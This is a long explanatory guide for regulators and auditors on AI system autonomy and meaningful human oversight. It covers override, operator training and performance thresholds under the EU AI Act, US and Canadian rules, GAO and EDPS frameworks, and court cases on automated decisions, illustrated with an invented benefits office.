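# What regulators and auditors should ask about an AI system's autonomy: human override, operator training and performance thresholds

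## What is being asked when someone asks how autonomous an AI system is?

The autonomy of an AI system is the range of decisions it makes or actions it takes without a person approving each one. A spam filter that deletes messages overnight has some autonomy, and so does a program that refuses loans or a car that changes lanes by itself. Regulators decide whether a system may be sold or used, and auditors check what an organisation claims about the systems it runs. Both need to know how much control people still have once software has taken over part of the work.

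It is more useful to think of autonomy as delegated authority than as a trait that a machine gains as it gets cleverer, which is the everyday sense of the word. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, said that autonomy results when someone delegates a decision to an entity that may then act within specific boundaries. On this view, describing a system's autonomy means saying who delegated which decision and where the boundaries lie. The board added that no machine and no person is autonomous in the strict sense.

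It also separated automated systems, which follow fixed rules without deviation, from autonomous ones, which compose and choose among courses of action. This distinction matters to the engineers who test the system, but much less to someone whose welfare payment has stopped, since a twenty-line rule can stop a payment as completely as a neural network can. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sets the distinction aside in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which covers systems that run on predefined rules as well as those that learn from data. The term "automated decision system" includes both, along with software that only produces a recommendation on which a decision is based.

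### Why the model alone does not settle it

*AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) gives the example of a model that sorts patients for emergency care in an overcrowded hospital. In one version, a patient the model labels "ineligible" is automatically refused emergency care. In another, a nurse who knows the patient's history judges the label wrong and overrides it. The system is much more autonomous in the first version, even though the model is the same.

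Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the same argument for AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps using tools. They fix the model, the tools and the user's request (a question about the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and vary only the user's role. At the lowest level, the user plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms. At the second, the user and agent divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At the third, the agent leads, and the user can comment or pause it but may have no means of taking control. At the fourth, the user only approves, and at the fifth, the user only observes. Even an agent that can do very little because its only tool is a calculator is highly autonomous if it runs all day with nobody watching. A capability test score is therefore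 weak evidence of how much authority the deployed system holds.

Autonomy can also shift after release with no change to the product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let it run without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a move from approving actions to watching and stepping in.

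That reading is plausible, but the company was studying its own product, in a field where output is unusually easy to check, and experienced users may have been attempting harder tasks. Whatever the cause, the increase in unapproved sessions matters to an auditor, who would not see it in a file that records only the default setting.

### Three arrangements and an invented benefits office

Writers on oversight usually sort systems by whether a person is in, on or out of the "loop". *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, summarises a common version. A human in the loop influences every decision, as in health informatics. A human on the loop supervises and intervenes only when necessary, as in industrial robotics. When the human is out of the loop, the system acts alone because people lack the expertise or the reaction time, as in collision detection.

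The labels are ambiguous. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* classifies the nurse as "on the loop", but if no patient can be turned away until the nurse has considered the case, many people would say "in the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the spatial metaphor with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if no decision is made, and a switch if the decision is made anyway but the person could have prevented or changed it.

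Baum and Laux give the example of a single car. The driver is a gate for lane changes, because the car waits for confirmation before making one, and a switch for routing, because the car picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. In an emergency, the car brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, though somebody may have adjusted the braking sensitivity in advance, which Baum and Laux count as a form of control.

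The test reveals an easily overlooked difference between two adjacent levels on a well-known engineering scale of automation. As Baum and Laux point out, at level 5 the computer acts if a human approves, while at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. In an office with a backlog, the two levels have nearly opposite effects, because an unread case waits at level 5 and goes through at level 6.

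The following example and its figures are invented. A public benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month. Software from an outside company approves or refuses each claim and monitors ongoing payments for signs of fraud. Ten caseworkers work with the software.

| What the software does | Cases a month | If no caseworker acts | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a claim | 8,000 | The money goes out after two working days | A person monitors and can step in |
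| Refuses a claim | 2,000 | The claim waits | A person approves each decision |
| Flags a running payment as suspected fraud | 500 | The payment has already stopped | No person can step in beforehand |

How autonomous the office's software is depends on the decision. Suspending a payment that someone lives on is the action most likely to hurt them, and it is the one that nobody checks beforehand. A caseworker looks at each suspended case within ten working days and can restore the money, but by then the claimant may have missed the rent.

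The signature on every refusal may not be the strongest protection in the table. Baum and Laux argue that a person who must click "approve" for the process to run is a working part of that process, and that clicking without real judgement does not make anyone an overseer. Someone who is well prepared to intervene can protect people better than someone who approves every decision perfunctorily. The EDPS says that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and apply effective oversight as though the system were acting alone. One reason for this caution is automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it.

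### Who answers, and to whom

Responsibility for these arrangements is split among several parties. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. Baum and Laux take both terms from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The operator is the person who works with or supervises the running system and may intervene. In the invented case, the software company is the provider, the benefits office is the deployer and the caseworkers are the operators. The decisions affect the claimants, who have none of these roles.

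Each party controls a different part of the system's autonomy. The company decides whether the screen has a button for holding a payment. The office decides how many cases a caseworker must clear in a day, and whether disagreeing with the software counts against them. The caseworker controls only the case on the screen, within limits that others have set. An inquiry that examines only the caseworker will therefore miss most of the choices that mattered.

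A regulator asks whether someone may release the system or use it for a particular purpose, and then permits it, sets conditions or refuses. An auditor asks whether a safeguard works as the organisation says it does, and so needs a statement to test. Audit frameworks such as the US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) give auditors questions and procedures for this work. The two can reach different answers. For example, the caseworkers' review might run exactly as the office describes while the software still refuses so many valid claims that no regulator should allow it.

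Auditors call a safeguard a control, and they have long examined a control's design, implementation and operating effectiveness separately. A commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries legal articles, applies this distinction to the promise in many AI policies that people will review the system's output. In the benefits office, the promise is that a caseworker reviews every refusal.

Design concerns whether the review would catch wrong refusals if everyone followed the procedure. The design is poor if the screen shows only the software's recommendation and an unexplained confidence score, because even a diligent caseworker then has little basis for judging the recommendation. Implementation concerns whether the review exists in the live workflow. The written procedure may require a signature on every refusal, but a software update may let refusals of small claims through unsigned. Operating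 effectiveness concerns whether the review worked throughout the period under audit. A caseworker may have every formal right to disagree but still have several hundred items to clear before the end of the day. Mondaq treats this as a different control environment from one in which the reviewer has time and support to say no.

Evidence of operation includes records of approvals, overrides, cases passed to a superior, and what was available to the reviewer. These records are not the control itself, though they are easily mistaken for it. A log with 2,000 signatures shows only that somebody signed 2,000 times, and a thoroughly documented process can still fail.

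### When is oversight effective?

To judge design or operation, an auditor needs some idea of what makes a good overseer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and identifies four conditions, each necessary for a person to do that reliably.

- **Causal power.** The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button; for a tool that ranks university applicants, the freedom to disregard the ranking may be enough. A stop button that does not work is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.
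- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about what the system is doing, what might go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The person can choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can destroy this, and so can the job itself, for instance if supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's attention drifts.
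- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. A racist overseer of university admissions could use the power to override to make outcomes worse. Conflicts of duty are a less lurid case: a manager whose job is to invite only the best candidates has a reason to leave an unfair ranking alone.

On this account, moral responsibility consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control together. A caseworker who had no access to the relevant documents was therefore not morally responsible for failing to spot the error, even if they signed the form. Sterz and colleagues warn against applying this idea directly in law, where definitions of responsibility vary. It is still a useful check on any procedure that collects signatures from people who could not have known about an error.

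The difficulty is the word "sufficient", which appears in the definitions of both power and knowledge. Sterz and colleagues leave it vague deliberately, because needs differ between a factory floor and an admissions office, and because they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They do not say how much is enough, but an auditor has to decide that before signing a report. Even when all four conditions are met, the auditor still does not know how many wrong refusals the caseworkers catch.

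In a later framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include results in the definition. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it, so as to reduce the risks sufficiently. They measure its effectiveness by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe. The framework grew out of a week-long seminar in Germany in 2025, which *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) documents. An auditor can inspect the four conditions before anything has gone wrong, but needs data to show that oversight reduces harm.

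Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The benefits software might pass a claim to a caseworker when income records contradict what the claimant declared, a case the EDPS also uses. Error detection is harder because the caseworker has to notice a wrong refusal without any signal from the system. The most ambitious aim is synergy, in which the person and system together do better than either would alone. This requires caseworkers to leave correct decisions standing as well as overturn wrong ones, so an office cannot prove synergy by counting overrides.

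Nor can one person do all the overseeing. Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient.
- **Systemic oversight** looks across many cases, as when a designer sees a model's performance drifting and retrains it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

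The benefits office needs all three. Its ten caseworkers each see about 200 of the 2,000 refusals a month. If the software began refusing twice as many claims from self-employed people, no single caseworker would probably notice, but an analyst with the monthly totals could. A caseworker who both decides claims with the software and supervises it also lacks the critical distance of someone outside the daily work, which is why Baum and Laux recommend an independent layer.

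Extra layers also bring a risk of diffuse responsibility. Gaube and colleagues found this risk between two formally designated overseers when they documented a hiring system in these terms. In the benefits office, the caseworker and the analyst could each assume that the other is watching the fraud flags on a suspended payment.

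## Which laws and audit frameworks already ask these questions?

Governments have made parts of this account of oversight into duties, and audit bodies have drawn up lists of questions from it. The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach because it binds private companies as well as public bodies. A United States memorandum and a Canadian directive cover only the government's own use of automated systems. The audit frameworks and the EDPS's checklist are not binding, but they go into more detail about evidence than the laws do. Data protection laws, such as Article 22 of the GDPR and the UK's rules on automated decisions, also apply, as do the product rules for medical devices and vehicles.

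### The AI Act on override and training

The act's most demanding duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as lifts. Others are stand-alone systems whose purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and border control. Annex III also covers public authorities' decisions about who may receive essential benefits, so the invented benefits office would be using a high-risk system, provided that its software does more than apply hand-written rules.

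Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the risks, the level of autonomy and the setting. The provider may build the measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the law as amended to 27 July 2026, lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do:

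- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies. A caseworker might need to know that the benefits software handles irregular income badly.
- (b) Stay aware of automation bias, particularly where the system recommends and a person decides.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows a score of 0.8, the caseworker must know what the score measures.
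- (d) Decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Items (a) to (c) correspond roughly to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and items (d) and (e) to causal power. Their other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, have little counterpart in the list. It doesn't cover fatigue or a manager who marks caseworkers down for disagreeing with the software.

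The wording also concerns what overseers are able to do. The provider must supply the system so that they "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do these things, and a provider could meet all five items even in an office where caseworkers catch hardly any wrong refusals. A regulator could fairly answer that Article 14(1) requires effective oversight, but the article gives no measure of effectiveness.

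It is not obvious how item (e) applies in an office. Suppose a supervisor halts the fraud software after it has suspended 500 payments. The 500 people affected still aren't being paid. A halt in a safe state would have to include restarting the payments until someone had reviewed the cases.

Article 14 sets only one numerical requirement, which applies to remote biometric identification systems. These recognise people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

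The second paragraph of Article 26, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not specify how long training must last, require an exam or limit caseloads. The "support" requirement is the most likely to cover a caseworker with several hundred items to clear by the evening, but the third paragraph preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own resources.

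Deployers often offer weak evidence that they meet this duty. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but an auditor would also want proof that those people had training on this particular system and written authority to overturn its decisions.

Two further duties in Article 26 help an auditor. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must also keep the system's automatic logs, as far as it controls them, for at least six months. An auditor who arrives in December for an annual audit may therefore find that the deployer has lawfully deleted the spring's records.

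A deployer can also take on the provider's duties by putting its own brand on another company's high-risk system or using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). If the benefits office set up an ordinary chatbot to sift claims, it would have the provider's design and testing duties as well as the deployer's duties under Article 26.

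### The AI Act on performance

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must design risks out as far as technically feasible, control those that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also consider the knowledge and experience it can expect deployers to have. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The article does not specify who decides what is acceptable. The provider runs the process, so it will normally make that judgement, even though the risk falls on other people.

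Providers must also test a high-risk system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose and that they defined before the test. For the benefits software, such a threshold might be that at most 3% of its decisions are wrong. A provider that sets the threshold after the test can always choose one that the system already meets. An auditor can easily check for this by comparing the date on the document that sets the threshold with the date of the test.

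Article 15 also requires the system to reach and maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, a law firm's copy of the act's explanatory text, ties that level to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The state of the art is a poor guide where every product of a kind performs badly, so the level has to depend mostly on the purpose. The article sets no figure, but the second paragraph of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15* has the Commission encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

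However, the provider must declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, as the European Commission's *Article 15* page explains, and the deployer can test them. If the provider declares that 97% of decisions are correct, the benefits office can have experienced staff decide a sample of its own cases from scratch and check whether the figure holds for its claimants.

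### Dates, guidelines and standards

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the start to fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension if the technical standards are late again.

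A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the benefits office bought its software in 2026 and nobody redesigned it, claimants might wait until 2030 for the protection of Article 14.

One training duty already applies under Article 4, which requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. Legal 500 notes that, after the Omnibus, the article expressly says they need not guarantee any specific level of knowledge. An attendance record may therefore do much to show compliance, but an auditor can learn little from it about staff competence.

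Organisations also lack final guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 but had not adopted final versions by 20 November. *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describes the guidelines as non-binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. Those are more likely to clarify what effective oversight means.

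Under the drafts, which are provisional, putting a person into the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The law firm Arthur Cox summarises the Commission's reasoning as being that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose. Some Annex III systems are excepted from the high-risk class, for example those that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A provider that relies on this exception must document its assessment and register the system, and the exception never covers systems that profile people.

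The harmonised standards, which are technical specifications written at the Commission's request, are further behind. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the act. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. They published one standard in October 2026, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard to follow yet for oversight and accuracy, and must show in some other way that they comply.

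On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how these bodies write the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters to auditors because a standard on oversight could settle in technical language what the act leaves open.

### United States: seven practices for federal agencies

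American federal agencies have a shorter set of rules, and its deadline has passed. Memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets out seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test a system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor it in use, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals, and invite feedback from users and the public.

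AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used for certain listed purposes, including deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit and detecting benefit fraud. As in the EU drafts, human oversight does not remove the high-impact label. An agency could still argue that its caseworkers' judgement, not the software's output, is the principal basis for refusals. It would have to make that argument in writing to its chief AI officer, and an auditor could test it by checking how often caseworkers depart from the software's recommendation.

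The training duty is more specific than the EU's. Agencies must assess operators and train them periodically on the particular system and how the agency uses it. They must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. Agencies need the fail-safe only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices", which gives wide latitude to an agency that has never had one. The memorandum allows for safety mechanisms that have to act without waiting for approval, but the agency must still decide who oversees them and who is accountable for them. People affected by a decision must have access to a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal.

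Under the performance rules, an agency that buys software whose code it cannot see must test it by querying the service and observing its answers, or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. The impact assessment must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. The memorandum sets no accuracy figure, but an agency must have a plan to discontinue a system that performs below "an appropriate level".

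Pilots are exempt from these practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them, but the memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months. The officer may also waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it, recertify it every year and, in most cases, publish a summary. The practices do not apply to national security systems, the intelligence agencies or programs that only follow hand-written rules, even if those programs stop payments.

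Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the seven practices for each high-impact use, and must safely discontinue any use that does not comply. The memorandum required them to be ready to report this documentation to OMB, but did not require them to publish all of it. Outsiders can consult an agency's public inventory of its AI uses and its summaries of waivers, both of which are the agency's own declarations. An auditor needs the underlying records to check whether the operators' training took place or the fail-safe works.

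### Canada: when a person must decide

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board brought into force in 2019, bases the required human involvement on how serious a decision's effects are. A federal department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which gives an impact level from I to IV. Level I decisions have brief effects that are easy to reverse, while level IV decisions have irreversible effects. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

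Training requirements also increase with the level. Under the directive's original text, staff must have documentation on the system at level II and must also complete training courses at level III. At level IV, the courses must recur, and the department must be able to verify that staff have taken them.

Such a rule would change the invented benefits office more than anything in the AI Act or the US memorandum would, since neither contains a general ban on automatic decisions. If the office rated fraud suspensions at level III, its software could no longer stop a payment by itself. That rating would depend heavily on how candidly the office had answered the questionnaire. Requiring a person to make the final decision, a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, also doesn't give that person any extra time or information.

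### Questions for auditors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* lists questions for each recommended practice and usually specifies which documents the auditor should collect and review, and whom to interview. Practices 3.5 to 3.9 concern the performance of the whole system, including human supervision.

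| Practice | A question from GAO | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Documentation | How far do the documents describe test results, limitations and corrective actions? | Checks that they define the metrics and the tests done before deployment |
| 3.6 Metrics | "What is the justification for the metrics selected?" | Compares the metrics with the system's goals and constraints, and interviews managers and developers |
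| 3.7 Assessment | "Who is responsible for testing the AI system?" | Reviews the test method and data, and judges whether the testing was sufficient |
| 3.8 Bias | Does the system perform differently for different demographic groups? | Reviews results by group and whether attempts to reduce the differences worked |
| 3.9 Human supervision | "What procedures have been established for human supervision of the AI system?" | Collects procedures and workload assessments, and checks that the information people receive is accurate and interpretable |

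Under Practice 3.9, the auditor also asks how far the organisation has followed its own procedures, which is again a question of operating effectiveness. The workload assessments are good evidence because, in the benefits office, they would show how many refusals each caseworker must clear in a day.

The interview list is less satisfactory. It includes developers, user experience designers, programme managers and test users, but not the people who supervise the live system, so an auditor could follow it exactly without speaking to a caseworker. Practice 3.9 also does not call for an override rate or a catch rate. A separate practice on the workforce covers training. Under it, the auditor reviews training programmes, certifications and performance reviews, which are only indirect evidence that an operator can spot a bad output.

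GAO lets the audited agency set its own standard. The agency chooses its metrics, decides how much supervision is appropriate and sets how far the system may drift from its original performance before someone must act. The auditor then compares results with those choices, so an agency with undemanding goals could do well in the audit. An auditor who wants to criticise the goals needs a standard from another source.

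For technical checks, GAO drew on *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, a white paper that the national audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK first published in 2020. The paper warns that testing a model on cases also used to train it inflates its score, and that performance may drop on unfamiliar cases. An auditor should therefore confirm that the training and test data were separate before relying on a test result.

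GAO also cites the white paper's advice to measure accuracy separately for each demographic group. An overall figure can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 1,000 of the benefits office's 10,000 monthly claims come from self-employed people, and the software decides 12% of those wrongly but only 2% of the rest. It makes 120 errors in the small group and 180 in the large one, or 300 in all, so the company can truthfully declare 97% accuracy.

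### The EDPS checklist

The most detailed treatment of operators is in a data protection document, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026 for EU institutions to use on themselves. The EDPS describes it as a tool for reflection and finding gaps, not for formal compliance assessment. Ticked or empty boxes do not by themselves establish whether a system is lawful.

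Under its items on training, users should receive compulsory instruction on the system's limits before they start, then do exercises based on known failures. Institutions should review the oversight procedure whenever the system is updated, since a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. They should also periodically test how operators decide without the system's help. In the benefits office, this would show whether caseworkers can still assess a claim from the file alone.

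The checklist's items on override cover both the operator's authority and working conditions. The job description should state that the operator may override the system, and operators should be able to halt the whole system if they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. They should have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while supervising. More than one person should independently check decisions with legal effects, and the institution needs a way to resolve disagreements among them or with a system that reports high confidence. These items address fatigue and pressure from managers, which Article 14(4) leaves out.

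Under the checklist, institutions should also collect data on whether oversight works. They should record and analyse every override, track the error detection rate, and, where it would harm nobody, regularly insert artificial anomalies to test how quickly and accurately operators respond. The checklist sets no minimum detection rate.

It does give one example figure, an audit of 10% of decision logs that includes both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. A percentage can mislead in a small office. The benefits office has 500 fraud flags a month, so a 10% audit would cover 50. If 10 of the 500 flags were wrong, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about one month in three.

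Performance gets less space in these frameworks. The EDPS considers a system's design deficient if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, and says an institution should not put such a system into production until it has dealt with the risks. GAO is more permissive. When tests cannot give enough confidence in a system, it lists heavy human supervision as one option, along with relying on the system less or re-engineering it.

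### The frameworks compared

| Framework and its force | Override | Training | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: binding law, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Overseers must be able to disregard, reverse and stop the system | Deployer assigns people with the necessary training and competence | Provider sets thresholds before testing and declares accuracy |
| Vought's memorandum M-25-21: binds US agencies, with waivers | Suitable oversight, a fail-safe where practicable, human review for those affected | Periodic, specific to the system, with assessment of operators | Testing before deployment, then monitoring |
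| Canada's directive: binds federal departments | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Rises with the impact level | Testing and monitoring, with no general accuracy figure |
| GAO's framework: guidance for auditors | Are there procedures, and does the organisation follow them? | Do staff have the skills and training for their tasks? | Are the metrics justified and the tests sufficient? |
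| Five audit institutions' white paper: guidance for auditors | Not its main subject | Not its main subject | Separate test data, accuracy for each group |
| EDPS checklist: voluntary self-assessment | Authority to halt the system, workload limits, recorded overrides | Failure exercises, practice without the system | No production use if the system needs constant correction |

Few of these frameworks set numbers, and most of those numbers concern procedure. The AI Act requires that two people confirm a biometric match and that logs be kept for six months. The US memorandum sets deadlines in days, and the EDPS suggests its 10% sample. None of them sets a minimum accuracy for software like the benefits office's, a share of wrong outputs that operators must catch, or a maximum number of cases per operator. The AI Act comes closest by requiring the provider to write down its own threshold before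 testing. Once the high-risk duties apply, an auditor can ask to see that figure and the reasons for it.

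## Does a person really decide, with the authority and time to disagree?

When an organisation says that a person makes the final decision, it is often making a legal claim as well as a practical one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a decision very differently depending on whether that claim is true. Article 22(1) covers decisions, such as refusing someone a benefit, that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that the article is worded as an individual right but works as a general ban.

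The ban does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or EU or national law authorises it. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human review it.

A simpler way to avoid Article 22 is to put a person in the process before the decision takes effect, so organisations have a strong reason to say that somebody is deciding. Under the European guidelines on the article, an organisation cannot avoid it by "fabricating human involvement". They require the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

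Outsiders can rarely check whether a person really made the decision. Levitina points out that an organisation that classes its process as human may also conclude that it need not tell anyone about the software. A claimant who does not know that software recommended refusing the claim has no reason to ask how carefully the caseworker read the file.

A decision with real human involvement falls outside Article 22, but the system is still high-risk under the EU's draft guidelines and high-impact under US policy, so the duties for those categories still apply.

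### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

A person with full power to decide may still add very little if the outcome follows from a score that somebody else supplied. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details, and said that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

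The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the lender usually would not know how the score was calculated, and the agency, which would know, would not have to explain it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all consumer loan applications.

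Under the ruling, the software company in the invented benefits office may legally be making the decision if caseworkers nearly always follow the software's recommendations to refuse, even though a caseworker signs every refusal. The court did not set a percentage for "strongly", so borderline cases remain open to argument.

### Uber and Ola: a review that nobody could show

Drivers who had lost their Uber accounts over suspected fraud asked the company for information about automated decisions. Uber answered that its risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after a fraud signal, and the first court to hear the case accepted this.

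The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment. The court had no examples or figures for drivers whose permanent deactivation had depended on a conversation with the team after a temporary block. That evidence would have mattered most, because a team that really decides will leave records of cases that could have gone either way.

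The ruling was one of three linked judgments. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, reports that the drivers also won their appeal against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Those drivers wanted to see information including Ola's "fraud probability score" and how it allocated journeys. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* notes that Uber could not withhold the explanation as a trade secret.

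In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. According to the French regulator CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary blocks for suspected fraud and in both temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings.

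Uber is appealing. It calls the fine disproportionate and says people are now involved in these decisions (Hennis, 2026, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*). The AP accepts that the violations have stopped. A further collective claim makes allegations, so far unproven, about automated pay and the allocation of rides (Rechtspraak, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*).

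### The British test

The UK has made it easier to automate decisions and has also written the test for human involvement into statute. On 5 February 2026, its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

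A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person from their data. The parallel rule for law enforcement bodies, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, uses the same test but covers only decisions with adverse effects.

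In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, interpreted the wording to mean that a reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect it, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also understand the system's logic and limits and consider the data the decision was based on. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are insufficient because unchecked cases have had no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either.

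At the benefits office, nobody looks at most approvals before the money goes out, so those decisions are solely automated, though few claimants will complain. Refusals count as human decisions only if the caseworker really weighs each one. Suspensions are solely automated however careful the caseworker is, because the payment has already stopped by the time the caseworker sees the case. The office could still suspend payments automatically under UK law, but it would have to tell claimants about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain a human review. The ICO calls that later review "human intervention", to distinguish it from involvement in the decision itself.

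Under the ICO's draft, a system does not make a decision when it mechanically applies a rule that a person has already set, such as a shop's rule to accept only certain payment cards. This could narrow the protection, because an organisation might argue that a fixed rule for stopping payments is no different. That argument looks weak where the rule has to evaluate someone's circumstances, but an auditor should expect to hear it.

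The ICO also looked at how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most employers said the tools only supported their decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and picked the candidates. *Meaningful human involvement* concludes, from the evidence the ICO saw, that many decisions were in practice solely automated. It describes a manager who was trained to review every candidate, but who reads the "green" applications, looks at some of the "amber" ones and glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The decisions on the red candidates are automated, although the manager may have decided on the green ones.

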